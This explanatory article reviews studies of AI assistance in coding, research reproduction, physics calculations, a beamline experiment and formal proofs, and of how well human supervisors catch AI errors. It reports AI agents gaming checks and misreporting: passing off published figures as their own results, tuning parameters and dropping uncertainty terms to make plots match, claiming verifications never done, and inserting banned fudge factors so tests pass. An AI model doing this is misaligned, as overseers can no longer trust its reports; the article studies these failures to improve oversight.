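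Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but understood their code much less well. Among them, students with little background knowledge understood their first versions less than stronger students did, but the versions were equally accurate, so a teacher or employer who saw only the finished website couldn't have told the two groups apart.

Without the agent, its former users did only slightly better at adding features, although they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the chatbot did better. That comparison may favour the chatbot group, because a student who reached the same standard with less help was probably more capable. The researchers adjusted for scores on a 12-question test of prior knowledge, but such a short test can't capture every difference in ability.

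Students who pasted in instructions and accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, which resembles what happened with the professionals Ma and colleagues studied. Students also tended to understand more when the agent wrote simpler code, so a tool's design may matter as well as its user's diligence. Most students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they knew they understood less.

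These two experiments show people failing to learn something new, and they tested people soon after the task. They can't show that professionals forget what they already know, and the evidence for that is thinner. The Polish colonoscopy study raised the same concern in medicine. Outside medicine, Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the company removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system didn't use AI and the loss followed years of use, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly an AI agent might have the same effect. It does suggest that a firm that plans to rely on its staff when software fails should periodically check that they can still do the work.

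## Research checks with no AI, AI as assistant and AI in the lead

The professionals in Ma and colleagues' study chose how much to leave to the agent, so those who left it the most may also have differed in skill or interest. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that avoided this problem by randomly assigning teams to work with no AI, with AI as an assistant or with AI in the lead. The 288 researchers, who ranged from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams. They checked published studies in economics, political science and psychology at seven one-day events between February and November 2024.

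### A seven-hour day with three tasks

At nine in the morning, each team received an article, its data and code, and a picture of the results to check. The team then had seven hours for three tasks.

Suppose researchers test whether a training course raises pay. They have a file with the yearly pay of 100 people who took the course and 100 who didn't, and code that compares the two averages. Everyone earns $20,000, but two people who took the course never stated their pay, and the file has 99,999 as a placeholder for each of them. The code treats this as real pay, so the average for the course group is $21,600. The researchers report that the course raises pay by $1,600.

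The teams first had to reproduce a result by running the paper's code on its data and checking whether the published number came out again. In this example it does, although the number is wrong. Next, they had to find coding errors, which here requires looking at the data or the code and noticing that 99,999 isn't a salary. Finally, each team proposed up to two robustness checks, which are extra calculations that test whether a result depends on a particular choice of method. For example, comparing the middle earner in each group instead of the average would give $20,000 for both, and the effect of the course would disappear.

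Brodeur and colleagues chose studies in which they had already found coding errors that were not public. They called an error major if it could affect the study's claims, as the 99,999 does, and minor if it could not. They counted a robustness check as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the study's method supported its conclusion.

Teams without AI could not use any AI tools, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT. They uploaded the article, code and data without being allowed to read them, then followed its instructions. If ChatGPT couldn't run the analysis, they could run the code it wrote on their own computers, changing little more than file paths. The organisers trusted them to keep to these rules.

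The AI-led teams therefore had as much expertise as the other teams but could hardly use it. Their results show what ChatGPT could do with an operator who followed its instructions, but not how well an expert would supervise it.

### What the teams achieved

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time taken by teams that succeeded | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
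| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Reported carrying out two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

The organisers had run the original code with only small changes, such as correcting file paths, but 22 of the 35 AI-led teams failed to reproduce the result in seven hours. In focus groups the next year, participants described made-up reasoning, long debugging loops and a model that could take in only part of the material at once. Six AI-led teams proposed no good robustness check, mostly because their proposals were unclear or repeated analyses the authors had already run.

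All three groups missed most of the errors known to the organisers, about 85% on average. The share missed was 15 percentage points higher in AI-led teams than in teams without AI. AI-led teams didn't report significantly more false errors, so their main weakness was overlooking real ones.

AI assistance did not measurably improve any outcome. In focus groups, AI-assisted participants said AI had sped up their work, but their teams took an average of 11 minutes longer than teams without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The developers in METR's 2025 trial also misjudged how much time AI saved them.

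### The missing major errors

The 33 teams without AI found 56 major errors, and the 35 AI-assisted teams found 26. After adjusting for differences such as the teams' skill levels and software, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error per team (uncertainty range 0.3 to 1.7). The adjusted difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but the unadjusted difference is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). The difference also depends heavily on the teams without AI that used Stata, a statistics program. They found more major errors than any other group, and the number varied widely from team to team.

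If the loss is real, it matters more than the similar scores on the other tasks, because the purpose of checking a study is to find out whether its conclusion holds. A perfect reproduction can still contain an error like the 99,999. A journal that tracked only reproduction rates would conclude from the 94% and 91% that AI assistance did no harm. Counting errors wouldn't reveal much of the problem either, because AI-assisted teams reported about 2.1 errors each, compared with 2.7 for teams without AI. But only 35% of the errors that AI-assisted teams reported were major, compared with 63% for teams without AI.

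Overreliance is an obvious explanation. A team may have asked ChatGPT whether the code had any problems, received a reassuring answer and stopped looking. The types of error the teams found give this some support. AI-assisted teams found as many errors in data preparation as teams without AI, but fewer in the statistical analysis, although this difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Finding an error in the analysis often means comparing the article's description with the code, so people who read ChatGPT's summaries instead of the article and the code would be likely to miss such errors.

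Brodeur and colleagues split the AI-assisted teams into those that sent more prompts and those that sent fewer. The teams that sent fewer found fewer errors of both kinds and were less likely to reproduce the result, though none of these differences was significant at the 5% level. The chat transcripts therefore don't support the idea that heavy users simply stopped thinking. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of reliance, since a team that accepts ChatGPT's first answer sends fewer prompts than one that questions it closely.

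Inexperience with AI may have played a part. AI-assisted teams with more AI experience found their first errors sooner and tended to send fewer prompts, but the evidence for both is weak. The focus groups suggest that AI-assisted teams mostly gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and made the main decisions themselves. However, the participants already knew the experiment's results, which may have affected what they remembered.

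Brodeur and colleagues also raise the possibility that the teams differed in effort. Researchers who are proud of their coding may have tried harder when they had no AI, while those with ChatGPT may have felt less responsible for the outcome. That would be a real drawback of AI assistance, but it would have little to do with wrong advice. To separate these explanations, someone would have to check, for each major error a team missed, whether the team had asked ChatGPT about that part of the code and what it had replied. The transcripts are public, so this is possible.

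The participants had little at stake, because they were not paid for good work and became co-authors however well they did. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who earned money for right answers and were shown their mistakes rejected more of the AI's wrong advice, so professional checkers might miss fewer major errors than these teams did. The research-checking experiment also covered only 12 studies, and the only AI tool was ChatGPT with the models of 2024, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The AI-led teams showed no clear improvement during that year, but models have changed a great deal since.

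### Agents that run the code themselves

In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested two coding agents without human supervision. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks based on 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. An agent receives a paper's data and code, runs the analysis and answers questions about the output, such as how large an effect is or which item in a chart scores highest.

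Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Much of the code needed repairs before it would run, because software packages were missing or file paths pointed to folders on the authors' computers. Claude Code overcame these problems every time, but Codex failed to produce any answer on 17.8% of the tasks, even with extra instructions for fixing the code.

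The 93.4% can't be compared directly with the 94% of teams without AI that reproduced their result, because the tasks were different and some were easy, such as reading the label on a chart. Both figures also cover only results that people had already reproduced, so neither measures how much published research is reproducible. Claude Code answered every question correctly for 78% of papers, so someone who relied on it for a complete check would get at least one wrong answer for more than one paper in five.

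### When the data are missing

For ten of the tasks, the data needed for the answer were unavailable, and the right response was to say so. For example, one study of cheating in surveys had German and American samples but published only the German data. An agent should calculate the German figure and report "No Data" for the American one.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents three versions of these tasks. In the first, the agents had only the code and data. In the second, they also had the published paper. In the third, they had the paper and an instruction to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones. A supervisor might well give such an instruction in good faith.

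| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, data missing | Codex, data missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 90% or 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 90% |
| Code, data, paper and instruction to match | 94.1% | 70.0% | 60% |

(Alizadeh and colleagues give both figures for Codex in the first row.)

Access to the paper slightly improved Claude Code's total score, but on more than a third of its attempts at the tasks with missing data, it gave an answer when it should have reported that there was none. Agents tended to present the paper's published number as the result of their own analysis.

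Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the drop from 100% to 70% in the last row to the instruction. That explanation seems wrong for Claude Code, whose score had already fallen to 63.3% with the paper alone. The instruction does seem to have hurt Codex, which scored 90% with the paper alone. With only ten tasks and three attempts at each, neither comparison is precise. The instruction also had a benefit, since Codex now almost never gave up before producing an answer. But the same pressure to deliver a result may have made it persist with broken code and invent answers when there were no data.

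These false confirmations would be hard for a supervisor to notice, because a successful check also reproduces the published number. Their number depends on how often data are missing. Suppose an agent confirms 95% of the results it can reproduce, and wrongly confirms a third of those whose data are missing. If 5 results in 100 lack data, about 2 of its 92 confirmations are false. If 40 lack data, about 13 of its 70 confirmations are false. A supervisor could guard against this by withholding the paper from the agent, or by asking it which file and line of code produced each number.

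### Reproducing a result without the original code

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) set agents the harder task of writing the analysis themselves. They gave the agents the data from 48 economics and political science papers, descriptions of the methods and empty versions of the results tables. The agents never saw the papers, their results or the original code. In early trials, agents that could see the results had often copied them.

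The published tables mostly report coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is related to another. Depending on the agent, between 78% and 91% of the coefficients it produced had the same sign as the original, meaning both showed a positive relationship or both showed a negative one. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched 68% of the time. For the best agent, over 80% of the coefficients fell within the original estimate's margin of uncertainty. These figures exclude the nearly one-fifth of coefficients that the agents failed to produce.

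The largest share of the discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers. One paper left out the codes its data used for political parties, so one agent assumed that the code for Democrats was 100, and another correctly assumed 200. A human expert with the same description would also have had to guess. But an AI agent diagnosed the causes, so the division of blame between papers and agents is partly an AI's judgement. When Kohler and colleagues ran the same agents again, the overall quality of the tables was usually similar, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs.

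In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and one claim to test for each of 180 studies, again without the original code. It produced a usable estimate for 169 of them. In 80% of these it reached the same conclusion as the original researchers, but in only 24% was its estimate within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect. Some of the shortfall arose because the original data were not available for every study, so the agent had to use data from later replication attempts.

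For 82 studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the agent with researchers who had reanalysed the same studies. The agent agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of them and the researchers in 83%. This doesn't mean the agent was more accurate, because an analyst who agrees with a wrong conclusion is also wrong. The agent may have stayed closer to the paper's own approach, while the researchers were free to choose any method they could defend.

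Telling the agent to be supportive or sceptical of the claim changed the share of effect sizes it recovered by only four percentage points. Showing it only the paper's abstract instead of the full text also made little difference, which suggests it was not copying numbers from the text. Agents may therefore be most likely to follow the paper or the user's wishes when they can't do the calculation. Holtdirk and colleagues still recommend using agents to screen studies, not to replace expert judgement.

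### Whether people still catch the errors

The 37% success rate of the AI-led teams is out of date, because an agent with no supervisor can now run most published analyses when the code and data are complete. The 2024 finding that AI-led checks offered no clear saving is also out of date. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 for reproducing one economics study, while Holtdirk and colleagues ran their agent five times per study and capped each run at $5.

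The finding about major errors still stands, because none of the 2026 studies tested whether agents find mistakes in the original code. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, an agent that ran the faulty pay analysis and reported $1,600 would receive full marks. Kohler and colleagues' diagnostic agent found places where a paper did not match its code, one kind of error the 2024 teams were looking for, but nobody measured how many it missed. None of these studies scored agents on proposing new robustness checks either.

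They also had no human supervisors, so they can't show whether people catch an agent's errors. The 2024 experiment can't either, because it counted errors made by the studies' authors, not ChatGPT, and its AI-led teams weren't allowed to look at the work. Evidence from other tasks is discouraging, since AI help made raters less likely to answer correctly when the AI was wrong. A researcher who supervises an agent has more training than most raters, but also much more material to check.

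A new version of the experiment could use current agents, let the people in AI-led teams read everything, and count both the authors' errors and the agent's own. Better agents might find more of the major errors by themselves, but they might also give people less reason to open the code. The 2024 results can't show which effect would be larger.

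## Two scientists who direct AI agents

None of the research checks measured whether an expert who is free to read everything catches an AI agent's own errors. Detailed accounts of single projects give some idea. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, published in March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics paper in the last two weeks of December 2025. He gave it only text prompts. Under his rules, he could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by other AI models.

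The account appears on the website of the company that makes Claude, and Schwartz is an enthusiast. Chua (2026) reports in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* that Schwartz told a conference that language models would surpass human intelligence in five years. His long list of Claude's errors is more credible because it runs against his enthusiasm. His claim that Claude sped up his research tenfold is weaker evidence because it compares two weeks with the three to five months he thinks he would have needed alone. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were badly wrong about a similar comparison.

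### The calculation and the plan

When an electron and a positron collide, they can produce a spray of particles. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter, which is 0 for two back-to-back jets and 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. For three particles of negligible mass, it is

*C* = 6(1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)(1 − *x*₃) / (*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃),

where each *x* is a particle's energy divided by half the total energy. If the three share the energy equally, each *x* is 2/3 and *C* is 3/4. No other arrangement of three particles gives a higher value, so a collision needs at least four particles to exceed it. The simplest approximation allows only three, and its prediction drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The next approximation allows a fourth, and its prediction grows without limit just above 3/4. Schwartz wanted to replace this spike with a sensible curve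 by resummation, which adds up the most troublesome terms from all the later approximations.

He chose the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and check every step. When he asked the leading models for the whole paper in one prompt, they all failed. He then had Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each write a plan, merged the plans, and had Claude divide the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a file for each task and a summary for each stage, so it could look up earlier work. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft.

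The project took 110 drafts, 270 sessions, 51,248 messages and about 36 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours on oversight, or roughly one hour for every 900 messages, so he can have read only a fraction of them closely and had to choose what to check.

### What exposed the errors

Anyone could have caught some of the early mistakes. For example, Claude said it was ready for the second stage after doing seven of the first stage's 14 tasks.

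The errors in the draft were harder to see. The equations looked right, and the theoretical curves agreed with a computer simulation. But when Schwartz read the draft closely, he questioned a term containing the logarithm of 3, and Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". He found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding out why they didn't. A supervisor who didn't know what terms to expect would have seen that the curves agreed, as they would if the calculation were correct.

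Claude also produced a misleading uncertainty band. Physicists estimate this kind of uncertainty by varying energy scales that an exact calculation would not depend on and seeing how much the result changes. Schwartz had asked for three kinds of variation. Claude dropped one because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. Schwartz says the plots were "too good" but doesn't explain exactly how he found out. To a less expert supervisor, the false plot might have looked better than an accurate one. The published paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), gives an uncertainty of 15% to 20% just above 3/4 and reports that the curve still has a small jump there.

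Claude sometimes reported checks it hadn't done. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with the simpler approximations, it wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper. A supervisor who read only the word "verified" would have missed them, but Schwartz found them by comparing the documents with the paper. A patient reader who knew little physics could have done the same.

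Another error made a check circular. Claude had simplified a formula to the known part of the answer multiplied by a correction factor. When the factor is one, such a formula always returns the known part, so a match between the two is no evidence that the physics is right. The near-perfect accuracy in Ma and colleagues' notebooks was meaningless for the same reason. Schwartz needed hours of debugging to find Claude's error, and someone who didn't know what the formula should contain would have thought the test had succeeded.

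The most serious error was in the paper's central formula, which splits the calculation into separate factors for the initial collision, the three jets and the low-energy particles around them. Claude had copied something from a different physical system without adapting it, and every later result depended on the formula. Schwartz didn't notice the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he then took hours to confirm that the jet factor was wrong. In the corrected version, each jet's factor counts only motion out of the plane of the three jets, because that motion pushes *C* above 3/4. A supervisor who didn't know this would have seen a plausible formula and a draft consistent with it. Once Schwartz told Claude to derive the jet factor from first principles, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results that depended on it.

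Standard checks in the field, such as whether the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, exposed more bugs. Claude could do each check in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to do. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also had difficulty knowing what to check. Most tested the agent's code, but few tested for the actual defect.

Schwartz advises asking an AI to check again until it finds nothing new. This removes errors the AI can recognise, but Claude stopped finding errors while the central formula was still wrong. Too much pressure can also make the answers less reliable, because Claude eventually gave the answer Schwartz seemed to want. His own checking also missed a harmless error that remained after 110 drafts. The January 2026 version of the paper puts the three jets in the xz-plane, but the momenta it lists lie in the yz-plane.

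### Other models as checkers

Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations, and the models caught some of each other's errors. GPT also solved the hardest integral, and Claude then used the result. Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he still found cases where all three had missed terms. None of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities from a calculation or account for a leftover logarithm of 4π.

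Newer systems may need less supervision for this kind of calculation. 4gravitons, a physics blog, reports that Claude Science took a significant next step in an existing line of theoretical research for about $1,000, with little guidance. Schwartz's list is therefore a poor guide to how often current models make these errors, but a supervisor still has to decide whether to believe a result that looks right.

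### A patch that passed every test

Schwartz had to invent many of his checks as he went. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026), also a physicist, describes supervising Claude Code over 12 working days as it rewrote an established program for predicting how galaxies cluster. In this project, the agent could compare every function with the original program's output from the start. It resolved ten of the 15 documented issues by itself and two more with hints, but three needed Nguyen's judgement.

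One of these was a number, 0.27, that the agent had found by trying values until all nine predictions were within 1% of the original. The project's written rules banned such "fudge factors", but the agent treated the number as an ordinary free parameter. Nguyen asked what it corresponded to in the theory, and the answer was nothing. The number worked for the one set of cosmological conditions the agent had tuned it to, and would have given wrong predictions for others. A less expert supervisor would have seen only that all the tests passed.

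The agent had also spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions adjusting coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics. When Nguyen told it that the design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, it reaffirmed the design. It changed its approach only when he explained that a certain damping effect depends on direction. Although this is only one case, it suggests that a general request to reconsider is a poor substitute for knowing what is wrong.

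Nguyen's development log recorded the fixes but not who had proposed them, so the division of credit rests partly on his memory, which may be unreliable. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used AI to trace who had introduced each requirement in 638 conversations between people and chatbots. People did 75% to 89% of the work of setting goals, but the AI's share was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims. Ten other people who saw such an analysis of their own conversations changed their ratings of who had contributed what by nearly two points on a five-point scale. This shows that their first impressions were unstable, but because an AI also produced the analysis, it doesn't show that their revised ratings were correct.

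### Tracing decisions at an X-ray beamline

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) documents a physical experiment much more fully. One scientist directed a team of Claude agents for more than 50 hours over three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, using intense X-rays to map how tiny crystals pack together in thin films. A lead agent turned the scientist's requests into tasks for four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. Established scientific software did the underlying calculations. The scientist could change the goal during a session, and the first measurement for the new goal came a median of 22 minutes later.

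The system saved all 4,794 messages between the scientist and the agents. AI raters labelled each message by its purpose without seeing who had sent it. The audit then listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in the messages. It linked each decision to the idea it adopted. It also linked each correction to the original mistake, the person or agent that caught it, and the one that reported the fix. A link counted only if two of three AI checkers accepted it. The agents' saved file edits showed which decisions had changed the code.

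Counting messages gives a very different result from counting ideas. The scientist wrote 58% to 72% of the messages whose main purpose was to propose an idea, depending on the session, but proposed only about a fifth of all the ideas. The lead agent proposed about half of the ideas, often several in one long message.

The scientist made the first decision on 40% to 47% of the ideas that the audit could link to a decision. The agents did much to shape the scientist's decisions, more than half of which drew on someone else's idea or evidence, usually the lead agent's. But the scientist did more than approve proposals. The team adopted only about two-thirds of the lead agent's ideas, and 48% to 61% of the scientist's own ideas led to a change in the code, a higher share than for any agent.

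### Who made the errors and who caught them

The audit found 392 corrections. The table shows who had made each error and who caught it.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Errors made by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Errors made by the lead agent | 53 | 73 | 64 |
| Errors made by specialist agents | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Source of error not identified | 5 | 16 | 15 |
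| Errors caught by the scientist | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Errors caught by the lead agent | 41 | 66 | 69 |
| Errors caught by specialist agents | 29 | 82 | 48 |
| Corrections with two or more participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Specialists' errors caught by the scientist | 12% | 12% | 26% |

The agents made most of the errors, but they also wrote more than 99% of the text. The scientist's 21 errors were mostly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder, giving a value off by a factor of ten, or saying that no data had arrived when the files were already there. Agents caught 19 of the 21. Most research on human-AI teams examines only whether people catch the AI's errors, so it misses the benefit of the AI catching people's errors.

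The scientist tended to catch errors that made the results physically implausible. In one case, the agents had fitted an orientation to images with no valid peak. In another, the scientist had asked for a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was there without checking that it worked. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent found and fixed the fault in the code.

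The scientist caught a larger share of the specialists' errors in the third session (26%), perhaps because that session involved more analysis and less setting up. The numbers are small, though, at 3 of 24, 8 of 64 and 15 of 57. The audit leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so the scientist's true catch rate is unknown. A low share doesn't show overreliance, because an agent may have fixed an error before the scientist could see it.

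Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved several participants, so relatively few errors were made and corrected by the same participant. These percentages don't measure human oversight, because many of the corrections were made by one agent to another's work.

AI models did most of the labelling. Claude Opus 5.5 audited conversations in which the agents had run on Claude Opus 4.8, and the two may miss some of the same things. So Luthra and colleagues had two OpenAI models check all the correction histories, and these models accepted 84% and 79% of them. Among the histories that both accepted, the share with several participants is almost unchanged, at 58% to 70%. A human annotator accepted 18 of 21 correction histories but only 8 of 13 randomly chosen decision histories. The human annotators' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so they may not have been independent. The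 finding about corrections is therefore fairly solid, but the figures on whose ideas shaped each decision are rougher.

Outsiders could not audit most AI research systems this way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run.

### Two ways of directing and checking

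Schwartz's project was AI-assisted work even though Claude did every calculation, because he set the direction and eventually checked each step. In the X-ray experiment, the lead agent made 53% to 58% of all decisions, so the detailed work was closer to AI-led, but the scientist still set the goals.

Schwartz mostly checked written work after Claude had produced it, while the X-ray scientist watched results arrive and made corrections during the session. The AI agents at the beamline also had more evidence to check against. They could use calibration measurements, data files and new images to correct each other's wrong statements without having the answer in advance. In Schwartz's project, the main outside check was the simulation, and Claude had adjusted parameters to match it. The additional evidence may be why the beamline agents caught so many of each other's errors, though they also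 ran on a newer model.

In both projects, the scientist's expertise mattered most for catching errors that left the work looking orderly. Someone with less knowledge could have compared a plan with a list of finished tasks or noticed points on the wrong grid, but would have had more trouble spotting a plausible formula from the wrong system. Schwartz was working in the field he knew best, so his success is weak evidence of how a scientist would do in a second field, where the expertise paradox applies.

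### Verification debt

Claude's formula did so much damage because the rest of the paper relied on it before anyone had checked it properly. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, call the checking that remains to be done in such cases verification debt. The term already described unchecked AI-written code, as in LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), and Celik and Al-Hashimi apply it to research. An unchecked idea becomes a debt when a later claim or decision depends on it, even if the idea turns out to be true. It is not a debt while everyone treats it as provisional.

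They give two causes. AI produces material faster than experts can evaluate it, and evaluating it may take more knowledge or attention than the researcher has. Their remedy is a shared map of the project that links its questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. The map records whether each item came from a person or an AI, who checked it and when. At certain points, called decision gates, work stops until either someone has checked the claims that the next stage depends on or the person in charge has explicitly accepted the risk. If nobody on the project can judge a claim, it goes to an outside reviewer and the gate stays closed. Agreement between AI agents doesn't count as independent evidence if they rely on the same sources or methods.

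Gates help most when people check the steps most likely to be wrong. Suppose a result depends on ten steps whose errors are independent. Nine are each 98% likely to be right, and one is 70% likely. The chance that all ten are right is 58%. If an expert has time to check and correct one step, choosing the doubtful one raises that chance to 83%, while choosing any other raises it only to 60%.

Schwartz's project supports the diagnosis. A map would have shown that nearly everything depended on the central formula, giving him a reason to examine it early or send it to a specialist. But Schwartz missed the error when he first looked at the formula, so he might have let the work proceed anyway. His 102 task files already worked as a rough map, and Claude's unreliable reports of "verified" would have been just as misleading on a better one. Some mathematicians can avoid this problem by having a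 computer check their proofs, but Schwartz had no such checker for his derivation.

The X-ray audit shows that AI can reconstruct much of such a map from saved messages, which partly addresses the worry about paperwork. But the reconstruction was done after the experiment, so it couldn't have prevented any errors. A gate might not have caught the faulty step size either, because the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The gate would have had to require evidence from the measurements themselves.

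Neither project compared work with and without gates, and Celik and Al-Hashimi say their proposal is untested. They warn that a polished map may make a weak argument seem authoritative, and that a recorded check may have been superficial.

A gate is also more valuable when the work is harder to redo. Claude could recalculate its results quickly once Schwartz had found the error, so he lost mostly his own time by finding it late. An early check matters more in an experiment at a shared X-ray source, where hours are limited and the sample may change during measurement. A correct answer found the next day may come too late to use.

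## Mathematics and AI research where the AI does most of the work

Schwartz could judge Claude's physics because he could have done the calculation himself. In late 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so nobody could check the arguments against a known answer. People who rate the work of a stronger model are in a similar position, and they miss many of its errors. Mathematicians have an advantage, because a computer program can check every step of a proof even if it could never have found the proof itself.

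### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a theorem and its proof. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert reader can fill in, but a Lean proof has to supply every step, or call a procedure that generates it, down to definitions and a few basic axioms. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails, however persuasive the wording. Aarhus University contrasts AI systems that write proofs in such a language with those that write them in ordinary prose, which human experts have to check.

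Machine-checked proofs can be far too long for anyone to read. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof from 1995 took experts months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a Lean proof with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. To know what Lean has confirmed, a person needs to read only the statement of the theorem, which fits on one line, and the definitions it uses.

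That reading is essential, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, gives an example. Someone wants to prove that every prime number above 2 is odd. The file has a theorem called "primes_are_odd", but it states that if *p* is prime and *p* equals 4, then *p* is odd. Lean accepts the proof because 4 isn't prime, so no number meets both conditions, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption. Someone who saw only the theorem's name and Lean's approval would think Lean had confirmed the general claim.

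A formal statement can also be true but weaker than the claim in the paper, or the author may have added an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. At the extreme, an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Added axioms are easy to detect because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but that list doesn't show whether a definition means what mathematicians usually mean by it.

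Wrong statements can be more common among accepted proofs than among attempted ones. Suppose an AI tries to prove 100 hard theorems in Lean, which rejects every invalid proof. It states 98 correctly and proves five of them. It misstates the other two in ways that make them easy, and proves both. Lean accepts all seven proofs, so 2% of the attempted statements are wrong, but 29% of the accepted ones are. A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend it checking that the statements match the intended theorems.

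### Three results of late 2026

Google DeepMind's agents proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 counts as a number, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Its "5-torsion" consists of the elements for which combining five copies gives the identity, the group's equivalent of the number 1.

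In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average size of the 5-torsion is exactly 2 across imaginary quadratic fields, number systems built from the square root of a negative number. The possible sizes are 1, 5, 25 and so on, so the average would be 2 if, for example, three-quarters of the fields had size 1 and the rest had size 5. 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that mathematicians settled the same question for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they hadn't even shown that the average stays below some limit.

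Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits the initial discovery and the later advances to Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents. Cogentic worked under the guidance of Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and DeepMind, who also used another AI, Aletheia 2. According to 凤凰网, Pagano was the only human collaborator, and Cogentic wrote the Lean version itself without adding any axioms. "Guidance" could mean that Pagano supplied an important idea, or only that he told the agents which of their ideas looked promising. A record of their exchanges, like the one from the X-ray experiment, would show which of these he did.

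Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in the late 2000s. It concerns how many times a computer has to look at its input. An ordinary computer reads one bit at a time, while a quantum computer can spread a single look over many bits. After a limited number of looks, the quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits. The conjecture is that if this chance varies much from input to input, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it.

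PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃, where each *x* is 0 or 1. Flipping the fourth bit changes the value by 0.5, and flipping any other changes it by at most 0.2. An ordinary computer can therefore read the fourth bit first, then the most influential remaining bit, and soon predict the quantum computer's answer. This means a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

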